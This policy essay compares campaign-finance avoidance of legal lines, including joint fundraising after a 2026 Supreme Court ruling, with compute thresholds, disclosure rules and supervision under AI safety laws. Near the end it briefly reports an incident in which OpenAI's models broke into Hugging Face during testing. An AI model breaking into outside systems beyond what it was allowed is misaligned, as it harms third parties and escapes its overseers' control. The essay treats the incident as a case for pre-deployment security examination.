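The U.S. Supreme Court took the argument a step further in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), which ended the caps on party spending coordinated with candidates. In 2026 those caps ranged from $65,300 in most House races to about $4.1 million in the largest Senate race. The Court heard the case in December 2025. The Trump administration had declined to defend the caps, so the Court appointed a lawyer to do it.

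Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, counted three safeguards already in place: the limits on gifts to candidates, the earmarking rule and disclosure. The caps were a fourth, and they restricted what parties could say in support of their own candidates. He also noted that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and that there was no evidence donors had used this to buy favors.

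Justice Kagan's dissent explained how a donor could now get around the $7,000 limit on gifts to a candidate for the primary and general elections combined. A candidate forms a joint fundraising committee with the national party and the state parties, and the donor writes one check to that committee.

| Recipient | Most the donor can give |
| --- | --- |
| Candidate | $7,000 |
| National party committee | $44,300 |
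| 50 state party committees, at $10,000 each | $500,000 |
| Total | $551,300 |

The state parties can pass their shares to the national party, and often do so within a day. In October 2020, for example, the Alaska Republican Party received almost $2.7 million from President Trump's joint committee and sent the same amount to the national party that day. Before the ruling, caps let the national party spend only a little of this money on the candidate's own bills, but now it can pay for the candidate's ads, rent and catering. The donor's $551,300 can therefore help the candidate almost as much as a direct gift of that size, which would be almost 79 times the legal limit.

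The earmarking rule doesn't stop this, because the donor never has to tell anyone where the money should go. Kavanaugh replied that a donor who merely expects a party to help a candidate has given up control of the money, and that this expectation is not corruption. He said that if officials were failing to catch donors who did give instructions, they should enforce the rule better rather than limit speech further.

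When the Court relied on the earmarking rule in June 2026, the FEC had too few commissioners to enforce it, which made the rule a less reassuring safeguard. The majority noted, however, that the law allows some private lawsuits when the agency fails to act.

Kagan also had evidence that Roberts lacked in 2014. Roberts had dismissed as unrealistic the idea of a $500,000 check to a candidate and most of a party's state committees, partly because state parties had little reason to send their money elsewhere. By 2024 Kamala Harris had a joint committee with 50 state parties and Donald Trump had one with 48, and several donors to each gave the maximum. Congress could still try the narrower remedy Roberts suggested and restrict transfers between party committees, but twelve years after he suggested it, those transfers remain unlimited.

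## Where does the comparison with campaign finance break down?

Getting under a compute threshold would cost most large AI developers far more than dropping the words "vote for" cost an advertiser. Courts will probably also let lawmakers write AI triggers more loosely than rules on election ads. Both differences make AI triggers harder to evade. But AI companies have more say in where the line goes, and technical progress makes it outdated much faster.

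### What does avoidance cost?

By leaving a few words out of its 1996 ads, the AFL-CIO could legally spend $35 million of union money on the ads. An AI developer that stays under a compute threshold makes nearly the opposite trade, giving up computing power it wanted to use in return for avoiding what is mostly paperwork.

Whether a developer gains by cutting a training run to avoid the duties in the state laws depends on how large a model it wanted. Suppose those duties cost a large developer $5 million a year, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and each model earns money for one year. The table compares two developers that cut a planned training run to 9.9 × 10^25 operations. The larger planned run matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, and the earnings are invented.

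| Planned run | Cut needed | Training cost saved | Earnings lost | Net price of avoidance | Cost of duties avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 18 percent | $21 million | $23 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | 78 percent | $361 million | $1 billion | $639 million | $5 million |

The first developer comes out $3 million ahead by avoiding the law, while the second would lose $634 million. A small cut in computing costs little because a profit-seeking developer keeps adding computing until the last dollar spent on it brings in little more than a dollar. Deeper cuts remove computing that would have earned much more per dollar.

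The drawbacks of avoidance therefore deter companies at the frontier, but do little to deter those just above the line. A company with less than $500 million in revenue has little reason to avoid the line, because crossing it would bring only the basic duties. A company with large revenue from another business and a modest AI project, such as the supermarket chain that trains its own model, is more likely to try.

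The protection also fails when a developer can use less compute without losing much capability, for example through distillation. The developer might then avoid the law while giving up almost nothing.

Heavier duties would make avoidance more attractive. Toner and Fist, summarizing an early series of expert workshops on frontier AI, warned that strict requirements would push developers to find creative ways of counting their compute. Suppose a law made developers wait two weeks before releasing a covered model, which is about as long as the limit on GPT-5.6 lasted. If each day of delay cost $20 million, the wait would cost $280 million. The developer of the Grok-sized model still wouldn't shrink it, but a developer that could get its model under the threshold for $100 million probably would.

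A developer could also violate the law by hiding part of a training run. Transformer considered this vanishingly unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That argument is convincing for a run kept entirely secret, but less so for a developer that reads an unclear counting rule in its own favor, since that doesn't require a lie.

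### How far does the First Amendment reach?

Courts demand precision from campaign finance law because it restricts political speech. An AI law can affect speech by limiting how developers build and release models, or by making them publish reports.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged rules on how developers build models. In April 2026 it sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. According to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026), the company argued that the law restricts how developers design AI systems and compels speech on contentious issues. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) reports that xAI called an AI model a form of protected expression, and that the Justice Department joined its lawsuit. If courts agreed, a limit on training might look to them like a limit on publishing,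 and they might demand a line as precise as the magic words.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the parameters that training produces. They discuss a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing rule covering his encryption program. A trial judge treated software as speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine instead of communicating with people. The case is not binding precedent, but weights resemble object code in that nobody reads them to learn what their developer thinks.

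Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for AI models if it gives developers fair procedures. They think a law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend in court, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The three state frontier laws don't require licenses, so their main constitutional problem is that they compel developers to publish reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests for such laws:

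- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Most laws pass it.

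California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI challenged the law in *xAI v. Bonta*, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it for xAI while the case continues. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, written by supporters of the law, describes the case as the first challenge to transparency laws as applied to the AI industry.

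The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but held that it had not shown this was likely.

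Bernal was also fairly tolerant of loose wording. AB 2013 lists twelve topics that a summary must cover but doesn't limit the summary to them, much as the eight phrases in *Buckley* were only examples. xAI objected that it could not know what else to include, and Bernal replied that an open-ended list was probably clear enough. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

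A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reports may matter more for AI safety laws. Business groups sued over California's requirement that large companies report their greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that on November 9 a divided panel let the state keep requiring companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The majority treated these figures as commercial facts that help investors.

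The panel applied strict scrutiny to two other duties and found both likely unconstitutional. One was to report emissions from sources a company does not control, such as its suppliers, and the other was to assess climate risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges objected to requiring companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to express value judgments on a politically contested subject.

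Sokhansanj and Arnold describe two earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that support the same conclusion. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, though it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online businesses give opinions on the risk that children would see harmful content.

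None of these rulings concerns a frontier AI safety law, so the last column of the table is a prediction.

| What a developer must disclose | Closest precedent | Chance of surviving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's release date, languages and intended uses | Training data summaries; a company's own emissions | Good |
| A safety incident that has already happened | A company's own emissions | Good |
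| A safety framework | Existing social media policies | Less certain, because the law makes the developer write one |
| An assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate risks; risks to children | Weakest |

A state could defend risk assessments by pointing out that they describe a developer's tests of its own product and that customers want the results. A developer could reply that catastrophic risk depends on what criminals might do with a model, and that experts disagree about that risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could affect the reporting rules in all three state frontier laws.

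In the climate case, the judges objected to what companies had to write, not to how the state decided which companies to cover. The climate risk law has the same $500 million revenue line as the state AI laws. The panel also rejected an argument that California should have required emissions figures only from public companies. Lawmakers therefore probably have more freedom to back up an AI trigger with a flexible test or an anti-avoidance clause than they would with a rule on election ads. But a better trigger achieves little if courts strike down the duties that depend on it.

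The FRONTIER Act would override the state laws on reporting. If a court struck down the federal reporting duties but left the override in force, developers would have no state or federal duty to report. The bill as introduced has no clause to prevent this.

### What changes when the law covers only a few companies?

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier AI, so a regulator could assign a team to each one. By contrast, anyone can buy a political ad, and the researchers who counted issue ads in the 1990s needed equipment that monitored 75 television markets.

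Officials could also check a developer's figures against the records of the data center it used. Companies train the largest models in a small number of big data centers, and Toner and Fist suggested that rules could require the operators to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing. If a developer reported 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the operator's records implied twice that, officials would know to ask why. This check works less well when the developer owns the data center. Toner and Fist also warned that heavy rules on big data centers could push developers to train on scattered or less advanced chips.

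A small group also makes individual supervision practical. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the law could have each covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found and on major decisions that could cause severe harm. This would replace deciding whether each update counts as a new model. The FEC could not supervise everyone who might buy an ad this way.

Supervising the company also avoids a problem with capability triggers. If a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability in its model, the developer has a reason not to look for one. That reason disappears if the law already covers the developer because of its size.

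But the same few companies also help shape the law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a rule and changing it, for example by lobbying. They argue that AI companies use their safety research to change the rules. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic cited the "nascency" of AI testing as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had urged the government in 2023 to help develop such tests.

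Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety research is useless, and the companies had a point that the tests were immature. OpenAI still had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy in 2026. But when lawmakers therefore leave the tests to developers, developers also decide what counts as dangerous.

A company that can get lawmakers to move a line doesn't have to redesign its model to stay outside it. California's legislators, for example, raised SB 53's revenue cutoff after opponents objected. AI companies have a reason to want the line too narrow, whereas the members of Congress who wrote the 2002 campaign finance rules had a reason to draw it too broadly, because many of the ads attacked them. A small regulated group makes avoidance easier to detect, but it also makes a weak line more likely.

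### How quickly does the line become outdated?

"Vote for" means the same today as it did in 1976, but the capability that 10^26 operations can produce changes within a year or two, and so does the meaning of "training compute". Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry observers' estimates that post-training grew from about 1 percent of training compute to between 10 and 20 percent by 2025.

They also list questions that a legal definition would have to answer:

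- Does repeated work count? Suppose a run needs 9.5 × 10^25 operations, but a failure forces the developer to repeat a tenth of it. The total is 1.045 × 10^26 if the law counts the repeated work, and stays below the states' threshold if it doesn't.
- When does training end? Suppose a model starts with 8 × 10^25 operations and keeps learning from its users, which adds 2 × 10^24 a month. It would cross 10^26 after ten months, without anyone starting a new training run.
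- Does help from another model count? A developer could use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, and then use the design to train a model below the line.

States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be above the threshold in California but below it in Illinois even though both laws use the same number.

Courts may be too slow to settle such questions for AI. They spent two decades working out the limits of express advocacy in campaign finance, but the early rulings were still useful at the end. A court that takes three years to decide which modifications of a model are "material" may rule on a training method that nobody uses anymore. xAI filed its case against AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, and eleven months later it was still waiting for an appeals ruling on whether to suspend the law while the case continues.

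Rapid change also makes the law harder for some developers to avoid. Once sponsors had learned to end an ad with "Call Bill Yellowtail", they could reuse the formula in every election. But a leading developer that stays under a compute threshold falls further behind its rivals each year. Rapid change does help a company that only wants to match last year's best model, and on balance it makes a compute threshold weaker than a line based on words.

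### Is bank supervision a better comparison?

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI companies to banks, whose regulators watch the whole company as well as its products. The history of campaign finance gives reason to expect that people will redesign what they do to stay outside a legal line. Judging from bank supervision, there may also be trouble at companies that don't try to avoid the line, because a company can meet its reporting duties while its risks grow. Supervisors may even notice the risks and fail to act.

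After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules from $100 billion. The bank stayed below the new threshold without hiding its size or splitting itself in two, and it failed in March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them.

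The incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face fits this pattern better than it fits the history of issue ads. OpenAI was already a large frontier developer, so a lower compute threshold would have made no difference. The important factor was how securely the company ran its tests, which an examiner might have checked beforehand. Campaign finance offers little guidance here, because a disclosure law has mostly achieved its purpose once a sponsor has correctly reported an ad.

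The comparison with banks has its own weaknesses. Banks get deposit insurance and can borrow from the Federal Reserve, which gives officials a lot of leverage over them. State AI regulators have nothing similar to offer or withdraw. Bank examiners can also use standard measures, such as a bank's capital relative to its risks, while experts still disagree about how to measure a model's danger. Regulators can close a failing bank and repay its insured depositors, but they can't recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them.

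Bank supervision is also a less helpful comparison for a company that stays just below the threshold, because examiners may never visit it. The history of the magic words is still the better guide for that company.
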